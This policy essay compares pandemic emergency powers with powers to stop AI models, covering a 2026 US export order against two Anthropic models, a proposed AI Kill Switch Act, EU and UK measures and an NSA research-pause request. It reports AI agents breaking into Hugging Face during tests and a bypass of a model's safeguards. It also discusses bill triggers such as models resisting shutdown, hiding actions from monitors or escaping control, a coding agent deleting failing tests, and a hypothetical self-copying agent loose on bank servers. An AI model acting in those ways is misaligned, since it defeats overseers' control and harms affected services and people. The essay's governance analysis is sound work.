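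Governments also break their own emergency rules. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, judged 115 of 853 declarations unlawful, or about one in seven, and found that autocracies were more likely to issue them. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that during the pandemic unlawful emergencies were instead substantially more likely among democracies, and that both a better rule of law and more permissive emergency provisions raised the risk. The rule-of-law result is surprising, but it may arise because countries with strong legal systems set more limits that a government acting in haste can break, and have courts that identify the breaches. New Zealand's nine days of unlawful restrictions, for example, are on record because a citizen could sue the government and win.

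US states that passed laws in 2021 and 2022 to restrict the emergency authority of governors and health officials had higher COVID-19 death rates than states that did not, according to *COVID-19 Mortality Rates were Higher in States that Limited Governments* (Zhang, Warner and Meredith, 2023), which summarises a study of all 50 states. The full study, *Factors limiting US public health emergency authority during COVID-19* (2023), found that such laws were more likely where Republicans controlled the whole state government and less likely where the legislature was more professional. The researchers attribute the laws mainly to rivalry between governors and legislatures, not to a reaction against pandemic restrictions.

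This finding does not show that the limits caused the deaths. Republican states also had lower vaccination rates, and a legislature might restrict a governor after a bad year as easily as before one. Still, the study helps balance Bjørnskov and Voigt's findings because it concerns the ordinary powers that health officials use to contain a disease, whereas they mostly measured powers such as censorship, which do not contain it. A sensible law would grant the powers that help with containment and withhold the others. For AI, such a law would let officials stop a dangerous model but not decide what a working model may say.

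### Switching off Fable and Mythos with an export law

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department that barred it from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including the company's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic said it therefore had to switch both models off for everyone.

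The letter gave no specific reasons. Officials told Anthropic that they knew of a way around Fable's safeguards, which were meant to keep users from Mythos's hacking abilities. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found the method. Anthropic replied that the method worked in only one narrow case and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do similar things. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but wants a legal process that is open, fair and based on technical facts.

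Some lawyers had more sympathy for the government. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* calls the government's case "persuasive". A way around the safeguards on a powerful hacking tool is a legitimate concern, and officials might have been right to act before they knew how far the flaw extended. They could have shown that the order was a proportionate precaution by giving Anthropic their evidence and a date for reviewing the order.

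Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review. The models had been under the order for 18 days. Fable returned gradually, while Mythos was at first cleared only for American organisations.

Export law was a poor tool for shutting down an AI model. It controls who may receive a technology, so it produced a complete shutdown only because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A company with such controls could obey a similar order and keep its model running for millions of Americans. The law also exempts export-control decisions from most of the court review that applies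 to other American agencies' decisions.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Six weeks later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) to create a dedicated power. They did so days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). The bill has not become law. If Congress does not pass it before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

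| Part of the bill | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million |
| Companies covered | Those that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year |
| Standing duties | Be able to stop the model, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down; report incidents within 15 days |
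| Trigger | The system resists a shutdown, hides its actions from monitors, escapes control, or does something unintended that kills ten people or costs $100 million |
| Who decides | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Orders | Any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident |
| After an order | The company preserves the model and its records, tells users and confirms that it has complied; officials check, and the Secretary reports to Congress |
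| Appeal | A request to the Secretary within 48 hours, then a federal appeals court within 60 days |
| Penalties | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions |

The bill's graduated responses are its best feature. Officials could have a company slow a model down, disable one of its abilities, suspend the model, or move customers to an earlier version before shutting it down. But the Secretary only has to "consider" requiring companies to build these options, so a later Secretary could require only an off switch.

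Some of the triggers are too broad. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Taken literally, this definition could cover a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault, which happens often and is rarely an emergency. The requirement that orders be proportionate would restrain a careful official, but it would not stop an official who wanted a pretext for using the powers.

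In another respect, the triggers are too narrow. The Secretary can issue an order only once an incident "has occurred", and the bill excludes anything that happens in structured testing. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) says the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face break-in and the June export order, but its wording may cover neither. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, though a government lawyer could argue that the test ended when they left the controlled environment. The export order followed the discovery of a way round Fable's safeguards, which was a danger, but none of the incidents listed in the bill had clearly happened.

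A clause on minor faults could also weaken the main duty, because a technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A developer whose off switch failed during an emergency might therefore escape a penalty by repairing it three weeks later. Congress could fix this by excluding from the clause any defect that prevents a company from carrying out an order.

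The penalties would burden small companies far more than large ones. For the smallest company the bill covers, $20 million is about 15 days' revenue from the system. A company that earns $50 billion a year takes in that much in three and a half hours. Penalties set as a percentage of revenue, as in European law, would put similar pressure on both.

### What the European Commission can order

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the documents are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then ask the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw the model from the European market. A company that refuses one of these "requests", as the AI Act calls them, faces a fine of up to 3% of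 its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers suit a danger that develops over weeks. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. That is good procedure, but it would be of little use against an agent whose copies double every four hours. The power to withdraw a model from the market also does not clearly cover switching off a model that the company uses only internally.

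The dispute over whether the AI Act covers unreleased models extends to these powers. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research and testing protects the tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other systems. The Commission can answer that the exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions" and that Hugging Face's servers were real-world systems. The companies can reply that the phrase refers to deliberate trials outside a laboratory, and that they did not intend their tests to be such trials.

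The Commission has a better argument for models that were already on sale. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks that come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. It would be strange if calling the work a test removed that duty. Reuters (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, said on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. An investigation could settle the question, but legislators could settle it sooner by stating that the exemption ends when a model reaches someone else's computers.

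### The British proposals

In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience has proposed emergency powers, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel has put forward an amendment on AI emergencies to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill suits such an amendment because, as the government introduced it in November 2025, it brings large data centres under cyber regulation and lets ministers direct regulated organisations to deal with threats to national security. Neither proposal had filled the gap in ministers' powers by November 2026.

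Until Parliament acts, the Civil Contingencies Act is the main fallback. It could probably support an order to disconnect servers if an AI agent were disrupting hospitals, banks or phone networks, since the Act lists such services. It would be much less useful against a model that had not yet caused harm, because the Act requires that an emergency has begun or is about to begin. The maximum penalty for disobeying regulations made under the Act is three months in prison or a fine, which may be enough to deter a data centre manager in the UK but is unlikely to deter a developer in the US.

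### A request to pause cryptography research

A government can also ask a company to stop work voluntarily. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team coordinating with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public.

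*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) reports that the companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. It does not announce a pause. The outcome may be reasonable, but the companies decided it themselves.

A request is quick and flexible, and it works well when the government and the companies largely agree. It also avoids a difficult court case, because an American appeals court ruled in 2000 that the constitution's protection of free speech covers computer source code. But nobody has to publish the reasons for a request, report it to Congress or say when it ends. A request is also not entirely voluntary when one of the companies lost its two best models to a government order six months earlier. A short public notice of the request, with details to follow once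 the weaknesses are fixed, would let legislators ask questions without helping attackers.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because discoveries may not stay inside one country or a few companies (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*). The NSA can ask two American companies to stop looking for a weakness, but a foreign laboratory may already be looking for it, and a binding order would have the same limit.

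### How the AI powers compare with the pandemic safeguards

The table scores the powers on the safeguards that the pandemic reviewers wanted, with a final row on testing. It includes the Civil Contingencies Act as a benchmark.

| Safeguard | US Kill Switch bill | EU AI Act | UK Civil Contingencies Act | US export order of June 2026 | NSA request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined trigger | Yes, but too broad in places | Partly | Yes | None disclosed | None disclosed |
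| Named decision-maker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proportionality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Unclear |
| Time limit | No | No | 30 days | No | None reported |
| Report to legislature | Yes, with no deadline | Not for each measure | Vote within seven days | Not for each order | None reported |
| Independent appeal | Yes, but slow | Yes | Yes | Very limited | Nothing to appeal against |
| Covers incidents in tests | Disputed | Disputed | Yes, if serious enough | Only if foreigners have access | Yes |

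None of the four AI measures has a time limit, although time limits are among the easiest safeguards to write. Under the American bill, a company that received an order on a Friday could wait until Sunday to request reconsideration, and the Secretary would then have five more days to respond. If the Secretary did nothing, the request would fail automatically. The model would stay off throughout, and the company might get a judge to review the case only after that. Congress could instead make each order expire after 72 hours unless the Secretary renews it with written reasons, and have a judge review the renewal. Officials could still act at once but would need evidence to keep an order in force.

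### Mistakes, abuse, foreign servers and dependence

The June order shows how much harm a mistaken shutdown could do. If Anthropic was right that the flaw was narrow and that rival models had similar abilities, hundreds of millions of people may have lost a product for little gain in security. Supporters of the American bill can reply that its graduated options would have allowed a milder response, such as disabling the model's hacking abilities, and that a mistaken shutdown would be temporary because the bill makes companies preserve any model they shut down. Both replies are fair, but restoring the model would not make up for the days that customers who depend on it had to go without it.

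The risk of abuse is harder to address. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". Kahn reports that some people therefore saw the June order as another punishment. Dean Ball, who briefly worked in the administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery". Others thought the company had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were. The motive is unclear from the public evidence, which is a good reason to require written evidence from an evaluation agency before a shutdown can last more than a few days.

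The bill's provision for suspending accounts could also be abused. Companies would have to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the terms of service, and an emergency order could require them to do so. The bill lets the company appeal but gives the account's owner no such right. Given how some governments treated journalists during the pandemic, Congress should limit these suspensions to accounts directly connected to the incident and let their owners appeal.

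A shutdown order works best on a company that controls its model and has staff in the country. The American bill would reach most leading developers, and officials could investigate abroad where the law allows. But it covers only companies that offer the model as a service and earn enough from it, so it would not reach a hobbyist running a downloaded model or a copy on a stolen server. A British order could disconnect machines in Britain while copies kept running in Singapore. Governments with large data centres could agree in advance to isolate suspect machines for a few hours at each other's request, then decide under their own laws whether to continue. They would have to exclude requests aimed at lawful speech, or an authoritarian government could use the arrangement against its critics.

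Shutdowns will become more dangerous as hospitals, banks and energy companies build AI models into their work. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the bill has raised concerns about business continuity. Mark Beall, president of The AI Policy Network, a group that supports the bill, answers that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". He argues that developers that can stop their agents will win customers in higher-stakes markets. This is plausible for a hospital choosing a new supplier, but it does not help a hospital whose current model is suddenly shut down.

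In June, Anthropic's customers could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that the order did not affect. That fallback would not work if the older model had the same fault or if an attacker had broken into the company that runs both. Operators of essential services should therefore keep a backup from another supplier, or a way to work without AI, and test it by switching off their main model for an hour on an ordinary weekday.

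## Public trust and compliance

A legal order works only if people obey it, and the police cannot watch everyone. Hallett cites the criminologist Susan McVie, who found that officers in Scotland took enforcement action against fewer than 0.5% of the population. In about 88% of encounters, officers did no more than talk to people, explain the rules or encourage them to comply.

People who trust the government are more likely to follow advice that nobody can check, such as opening a window when friends visit. They will go a week without wages if they believe it does some good, and they are more willing to tell a contact tracer whom they have met. The statistical link between trust and deaths varies from study to study, but simple arithmetic shows how much a small loss of cooperation could matter. Suppose each infected person would normally infect 2.8 others, people who follow the rules have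 75% fewer risky contacts, and infections fall in proportion to average risky contacts. Each case then leads to 0.9 new ones if 90% of people follow the rules, so the epidemic shrinks, but to 1.1 if only 80% do, so it grows.

### A clear message and its side effects

Boris Johnson ended the broadcast announcing Britain's first lockdown by telling people to stay at home, protect the NHS and save lives. Polling suggested that 94% of the public saw and clearly understood the message. Lee Cain, Johnson's director of communications, had developed it with an outside agency and deliberately left out the exceptions.

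Some people seem to have followed the stay-at-home slogan more strictly than the rules required. By May 2020, 56% of construction workers were not working, although the rules allowed building sites to stay open. Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, blamed the message, though shortages and cancelled orders may also have closed some sites. Hallett was more concerned about seriously ill people and victims of domestic abuse, who might have stayed at home when they needed help. On 11 April, almost three weeks into the lockdown, the government began telling people at risk of abuse that they could leave home. Two weeks later, NHS England, which had no part in writing the slogan, started its own campaign for patients with illnesses other than COVID-19. One extra sentence in the original broadcast could have told both groups that they could leave home to get help.

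The next slogan, "Stay Alert", was worse. David Halpern, who led the government's former "Nudge Unit", said it provoked fear "with no clear call to action". Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland refused to adopt it, but the UK government advertised it there. Scotland instead used the acronym FACTS for five things people should do. In a 2021 study, 1% of respondents could recall all five.

Slogans were also slow to reflect new science. SAGE agreed in July 2020 that ventilation was important, but ministers launched "Hands, Face, Space" in September without mentioning it and added "Fresh Air" only the following March. Hallett prefers the Japanese approach of teaching people to avoid closed spaces, crowded places and close contact, because principles like these can stay the same when detailed rules change.

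### Confusing advice with law

On 23 March 2020 Boris Johnson told people they could leave home for only four reasons. The regulations that took effect three days later allowed any "reasonable excuse" and listed several that he had not mentioned, such as taking children between separated parents. Official guidance told people to exercise once a day, but no law in England set that limit. In April the attorney general, Suella Braverman, warned a crisis meeting that the guidance risked misleading the public.

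The police also struggled to keep up with the rules. Ministers amended England's rules on international travel 57 times, and police chiefs once received a new law 16 minutes before it came into force. The charge was wrong in all 311 cases that prosecutors brought under the Coronavirus Act. About one in five charges under the other coronavirus regulations were also wrong (532 of 2,607). Most people who received an on-the-spot fine did not contest it, so prosecutors never checked those cases, even though some fines in England were as high as £10,000. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that confusion between advice and law undermined trust and compliance.

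Hallett wants a single website where people can look up the restrictions in their area. The UK Government doubts that one portal would suit every emergency, because different bodies own the information and different groups trust different sources. These are good reasons to repeat the rules in many places, but each could still link to one definitive version of the law.

### Leaders who broke the rules

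Catherine Calderwood, Scotland's chief medical officer, resigned in April 2020 after making two trips to a second home during lockdown. Neil Ferguson left SAGE in May after the press reported that a woman he was in a relationship with had visited him. But Boris Johnson's adviser Dominic Cummings kept his job after travelling to Durham and Barnard Castle during the lockdown. Researchers at University College London found that people in England clearly lost confidence in the UK government in the days after the Cummings story broke. People in Scotland and Wales did not lose confidence in their own governments in the same way, so general weariness with lockdown probably does not explain the drop.

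Reports of parties in Downing Street followed in late 2021, and the police later made 126 referrals for fines. In a YouGov poll that December, 46% of people said they were unlikely to follow restrictions over Christmas, and 21% of those blamed rule-breaking by the government. That is about one person in ten, the same as the drop in compliance that makes the epidemic grow in the example above. However, people do not always do what they tell pollsters, and some of those who blamed the government would have ignored the rules anyway.

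Rule-breaking also disrupted the response directly. After Northern Ireland's deputy first minister, Michelle O'Neill, attended a large funeral in June 2020, the first minister refused to hold joint press conferences for about ten weeks.

### Australia's unpublished reasons

Trust in the Australian government rose at the start of the pandemic, and most people accepted the restrictions. By the second year, acceptance had weakened, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Governments rarely published the advice behind restrictions or evidence that they worked, which made people think ministers did not trust them to understand it. The government also limited what its expert advisers could say in public, leaving others to explain.

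The inquiry panel's public consultation suggested that compulsory measures, especially vaccination, damaged trust the most. People with strong feelings are more likely to respond to a consultation, so their views may not represent the whole country. But the panel also thought that mandates had contributed to dangerously low uptake of vaccines that were not compulsory, a harm that has outlasted the emergency. The NZ Herald reported the panel's view that any future mandate would need a clear "social license" (broad public acceptance).

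The panel warned that governments cannot assume people will comply with similar restrictions next time. Planners underestimated the public's tolerance for restrictions before 2020 and could now overestimate it. The panel therefore wants governments to weigh the small reductions in transmission from harsher rules against the trust those rules would erode.

### New Zealand's vaccine mandates

The commissioners for the second phase of New Zealand's Covid-19 inquiry thought the government should have introduced and ended the vaccine mandate for border workers sooner, according to The Spinoff's *Covid-19 inquiry makes final findings on spending, mandates and lockdowns*. Ministers' decision to lift health care mandates also took too long to come into effect. The High Court found that another mandate, which covered people caring for their own relatives, was unlawful.

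The vaccine mandates affected employment for longer than ministers expected. Jacinda Ardern told the commissioners that the government had assumed people might return to work once a mandate ended. But in July 2024 almost 25% of education workers who had declined vaccination were not in employment, compared with 11% of those who got vaccinated early, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. Many employers also imposed their own mandates, and the commissioners could not say how many workers these affected because nobody had collected the data.

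The first-phase commissioners thought the loss of trust might have made New Zealand less able to respond to future pandemics, according to NZ Herald's *The Royal Commission of Inquiry into Covid-19 has released its first phase*. This is difficult to prove before another pandemic, but it is still a good reason to count job losses while a mandate is in force and ministers can still narrow it.

### Why unequal burdens weaken a response

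During Australia's Delta wave, people born overseas died of COVID-19 at 3.8 times the rate of people born in Australia, although their overall death rate had been the lower of the two in 2019. For people born in Tonga, the COVID-19 death rate was 80 times that of people born in Australia, though a few deaths can greatly change the rate in such a small community. The panel found no data that could explain the gap, so officials could not tell whether these communities needed safer workplaces, earlier hospital care or better information.

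Leaving some people without support is unfair and makes the response less effective. Someone who cannot afford to stay at home may go to work while infectious. Australia excluded international students and other temporary visa holders from income support, so many relied on food charities. Others left the country, which added to labour shortages when the economy reopened. By contrast, health services run by Aboriginal communities designed local measures with the government and helped to delay the spread of the virus, particularly in the first 18 months. In a 2022 model, da Silva and colleagues found that countries that distributed resources more equally had lower excess mortality, though this correlation does not show that equality was the cause.

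Enforcement was also uneven. One analysis found that in the first two months of lockdown, people from ethnic minorities were 1.6 times as likely as white people to receive a coronavirus fine. Hallett wants more research into why. Whatever the explanation, a community that experiences the response mainly through fines has less reason to help contact tracers.

### Whose cooperation an AI emergency needs

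A pandemic response can work even if some people disobey, but a response to an AI emergency may need complete cooperation from a few companies in the first hours. Suppose an AI agent's copies double every four hours, and cloud providers delete 99% of them. If one provider refuses and keeps the other 1% running, the agent will be back to its original number of copies in about 27 hours.

| Who | What the government needs | Why they might refuse | What would help |
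|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full records and a fast shutdown | Lost revenue, lawsuits, exposed secrets | Written reasons, confidentiality, a date for review |
| Cloud operator | Suspect machines isolated | Liability to its other customers | Legal protection for acting in good faith |
| Businesses | Repairs installed, backups running | Disruption now to prevent a harm that may never come | Tested instructions from a supplier they know |
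| Users | A tool given up for a while | Dependence on it, or doubt about the danger | A named alternative and regular updates |

Explanations for government orders matter to companies as well as to the public. In June 2026, the US government issued an order against Anthropic's models without explaining it, so customers had to guess whether the government or the company was right.

Businesses cooperate fastest when their own systems have stopped working. CrowdStrike's faulty update disabled about 8.5 million computers in July 2024, and the company reported that 97% were back online within a week, though many needed repair by hand. Businesses are slower to act in advance, as when they left patches uninstalled before the WannaCry attack. An AI emergency is likely to require them to act early and accept disruption to prevent harm that may fall mostly on others. Governments could help by paying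 for emergency technicians at small firms and clinics, which otherwise, like workers without sick pay, have to choose between losing income and putting others at risk.

### When companies hold the facts

During the pandemic, hospitals and universities could check much of what ministers told the public. In an AI emergency, the developer may have the only complete record, and many people will not trust its account. In a Pew Research Center survey of Americans in August 2024, 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. But 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively, so a minister repeating the company's account would not solve the problem. The survey predates the break-ins of 2026, which are unlikely to have increased confidence in either companies or the government.

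An evaluation agency should therefore examine the records itself and say which of the company's statements it has confirmed. Its experts should also be free to skip political events. Chris Whitty and Patrick Vallance, the British government's chief medical and scientific advisers, feared for their credibility and resisted pressure to appear at a press conference soon after Cummings defended the Durham trip.

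### Fakes, and losing a useful tool

Attackers could use AI to imitate the people giving instructions. In May 2023 a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, spread online and briefly pushed down American share prices. The local fire department quickly said there had been no explosion. A fake software fix could do more damage than an image like this. After the CrowdStrike failure, criminals circulated malware disguised as a fix.

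Governments should agree in advance on a few places where people can check that an instruction is genuine, including broadcast radio in case the internet fails. The British government's standing network of trusted online influencers could help reach people who ignore official channels. But influencers are easy to imitate because they have published hours of footage of themselves, so they should direct followers to an official page rather than give repair instructions themselves.

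No single speaker should claim to be the only source of facts. Newstalk ZB's *Covid-19 Royal Commission* (2024) reports that Ardern's phrase "single source of truth" was criticized as "unhelpful". A government that describes itself this way loses more credibility when it has to correct a mistake. In an AI emergency, its account would be more convincing if a hospital, a bank and an evaluation agency each confirmed the part they could see.

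People may also resist losing an AI tool. Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks in 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o with a newer one, but restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days after many users complained. Neither case involved an emergency, so people might be more willing to accept a shutdown if the danger were obvious. Officials should still expect some people to try to get around a shutdown, perhaps by using an unsafe copy of the model, and should name a safer alternative in the first announcement. If government departments keep using a model that everyone else has to give up, ministers should explain why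 before the press reports it.

### Who should speak, and what to say

Hallett thinks leaders should deliver the most important messages, with relevant experts beside them. Some witnesses worried that British scientists looked less independent next to the prime minister, but Hallett judged that the benefit of their expertise outweighed this risk. Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, led more than 250 briefings, which put a heavy burden on her and drew accusations of party politics. In an AI emergency, a minister could explain the decision and an agency scientist could explain the evidence. The developer should answer questions separately, so that the scientist does not appear to speak for the company.

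Optimism is tempting in a first statement. On 19 March 2020 Johnson said Britain could "turn the tide within the next 12 weeks", but England lifted its last legal restrictions 101 weeks later. Ann John, who co-chaired the government's behavioural science group, told the inquiry that admitting uncertainty early makes later changes look less like U-turns. A first statement about an AI emergency might read:

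"An AI agent has copied itself onto servers used by several banks. We think it escaped from a company's test, but we are not sure. Cards and cash machines are working. If your business uses this service, disconnect it now and follow the steps on the National Cyber Security Centre's website. Hospitals should move to their backup systems first. We will speak again at nine o'clock, even if we have nothing new to report."

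On the day of any shutdown, the government should publish its reasons, the agency's confidence in the evidence, and any legal order, which should be clearly marked as law rather than advice. If the government withholds details that would help an attacker, it should say so.

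## Reviewing, changing and ending emergency measures

Clear explanations help people accept a restriction, but the restriction can still stop making sense when the facts behind it change. Some governments that acted well at first kept the same policy for too long. Others relaxed their restrictions and were slow to notice when they needed new ones.

### Britain's second wave

Ministers in all four parts of the UK had no plan for leaving the first lockdown and had to develop one during it. On 4 July 2020 the UK government lifted most restrictions in England, despite advice that this was high-risk. Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland relaxed theirs more gradually. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that none of the four governments gave enough thought to a second wave, and that three responded to it too late.

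| Government | Autumn 2020 |
|---|---|
| England | SAGE proposed a short "circuit breaker" lockdown on 21 September; ministers chose weaker measures, then ordered a national lockdown from 5 November |
| Wales | Advisers called for more restrictions on 5 October; a two-week "firebreak" began on 23 October |
| Northern Ireland | Advisers recommended six weeks of restrictions; divided ministers agreed to four, from 16 October |
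| Scotland | Ministers quickly imposed strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn |

The inquiry thinks a circuit breaker in late September or early October might have shortened England's November lockdown or made it unnecessary. Nobody can test this, though Scotland's experience makes it more plausible. But Scotland's advantage did not last. All four governments waited until infections had reached critical levels before acting against the Alpha variant, and mainland Scotland went into a new lockdown on 5 January 2021.

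In February 2021 the UK government published a plan for lifting England's restrictions in four steps, at least five weeks apart. This allowed four weeks for the effects of the previous step to show up in the data and one week to give people notice of the next. Each step had an earliest date and depended on four tests, including that no new variant had changed the assessment of the risk. When Delta spread, ministers moved the final step from 21 June to 19 July so that more people could get vaccinated first. Many people were annoyed, but the plan had told them in advance what could cause a delay.

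### Auckland's long lockdown

An elimination policy is unusually hard to end, because a government that has kept the virus out has to let it spread, probably for good, among people who have no immunity from earlier infections. Under a suppression policy, a government can relax its measures a little, see what happens and tighten them again.

New Zealand faced this choice after officials found a Delta case in Auckland on 17 August 2021. The whole country locked down that night. Most of the country left lockdown after about three weeks, but Auckland stayed in it for 107 days. In early October ministers announced that they would move away from elimination, and Auckland then spent another eight weeks in lockdown.

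That time allowed many more people to be vaccinated. Only about a fifth of New Zealanders were fully vaccinated when the lockdown began, and by early December more than four-fifths of those eligible were. But the royal commission concluded, in a passage that Baker and colleagues quote, that "a more structured approach to strategy review" could have revealed the change in circumstances and let ministers consider another strategy sooner. Ministers also had few alternatives ready. RNZ's *Lessons from the Covid-19 response inquiry* notes that the commissioners found a "lack of planning for alternative future strategies" in testing and other areas.

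### New Zealand's remedy

The commission made two recommendations about this. First, governments should call an elimination strategy temporary from the start, including in the national pandemic plan. The public would then expect it to end, and officials would have a reason to plan for its end while things were going well.

Calling measures "temporary" achieves little by itself, because ministers can keep calling them that for years. Former decision-makers told the commissioners that people also need an end date, or at least some "light at the end of the tunnel". Missing a promised date reduces trust, as happened after Boris Johnson promised to turn the tide in 12 weeks. England's combination of an earliest date and published tests seems the best compromise.

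The other recommendation is an "external trigger", something outside ministers' control that forces them to reconsider. The law could require the government to review its strategy regularly and report to Parliament on whether it is still adequate. An independent board, with members from the public service, public health and outside government, could also review the strategy and publish its findings. The commissioners suggest a country could have either or both.

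Reports to a parliament can easily become a formality. In September 2020 British MPs had 90 minutes to debate whether to keep the temporary parts of the Coronavirus Act, and they could only accept or reject all of them together. They voted 330 to 24 to keep them. A board could examine one measure at a time, but ministers can ignore it. New Zealand's review group in 2021, led by former postal chief Brian Roche, advised ministers but had no duty to report to Parliament.

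For a board to work quickly, the government would need to appoint its members and a few staff before the emergency, and give it the same data that ministers see. At each meeting, the board should answer one question: would we choose this strategy if we were starting today? If circumstances can change on any day, a board that meets every eight weeks will notice a change four weeks late on average, compared with one week late for a board that meets every two weeks.

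Getting ministers to listen is harder. The board should publish its advice on the day ministers receive it, and ministers should have to accept it or explain their refusal within, say, five working days. People who designed the strategy should give evidence to the board but not sit on it. Public disagreement during an emergency will sometimes confuse people, as ministers may complain, but Auckland's experience suggests that otherwise the same argument takes place several years later.

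### Slow reviews and unfinished work

Full inquiries finish too late to correct a response. Sweden's commission delivered its final report in February 2022, 23 months after the first wave began. The British inquiry published its comparable report, on how ministers handled the pandemic, in November 2025, after 68 months. Baker and colleagues cite modelling that puts the chance of another pandemic on COVID-19's scale at about 20% per decade. At that rate, there was roughly a 12% chance that another would begin during those 68 months.

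The UK inquiry led by Baroness Hallett had more power to compel evidence than Sweden's commission, and it used its extra time to produce a more detailed account. But Sweden's commission also published a report on care for older people in December 2020, during the second wave. A slow inquiry can also release its most urgent findings first.

Air-accident investigators can recommend urgent changes before they finish an investigation. An army helicopter and a passenger jet collided over Washington on 29 January 2025, killing 67 people. About six weeks later, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) urgently called for limits on helicopter flights near the airport. It presented its findings a year after the crash. Versprille (2026) reports in *NTSB Cites 'Systemic' Flaws in Deadly D.C. Mid-Air Collision* that the board blamed inaction by government agencies, among other failures.

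Publishing recommendations does not ensure that governments carry them out. In October 2024 Australia's inquiry panel judged that the country was arguably less prepared for a pandemic than in early 2020, partly because people trusted government less. Australia has since opened its Centre for Disease Control, which addresses some of the panel's concerns but will not quickly restore trust. Britain held a large national pandemic exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025. New Zealand's government accepted most of its commission's recommendations only "in principle", which leaves it free to do very little to implement them.

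Hallett's inquiry is monitoring what happens to its recommendations, but only while it exists. A permanent body, such as a parliamentary committee or national auditor, will have to take over. Even the NTSB struggles with follow-up. *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the agency's head was still asking Congress to end a standoff over competing safety measures 18 months after the collision.

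### Restoring a suspended AI model

Decisions about AI can become outdated faster than decisions about a virus, because a developer can repair a model in days and a competitor can match its abilities within months. A restriction on one model achieves little once people can get the same help from another. It can also become too weak if users find a new way around the model's safeguards.

The American government's 18-day restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 is the best test so far of how a suspension ends. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company changed its safeguards by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, to recognise the technique Amazon's researchers had used. The classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stops more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says government testers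 examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is unclear what the government was waiting for. In Anthropic's tests, even its small Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. The company has an obvious interest in this account, but officials offered little to counter it. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Nobody outside the company and the government could check whether the model had met that condition.

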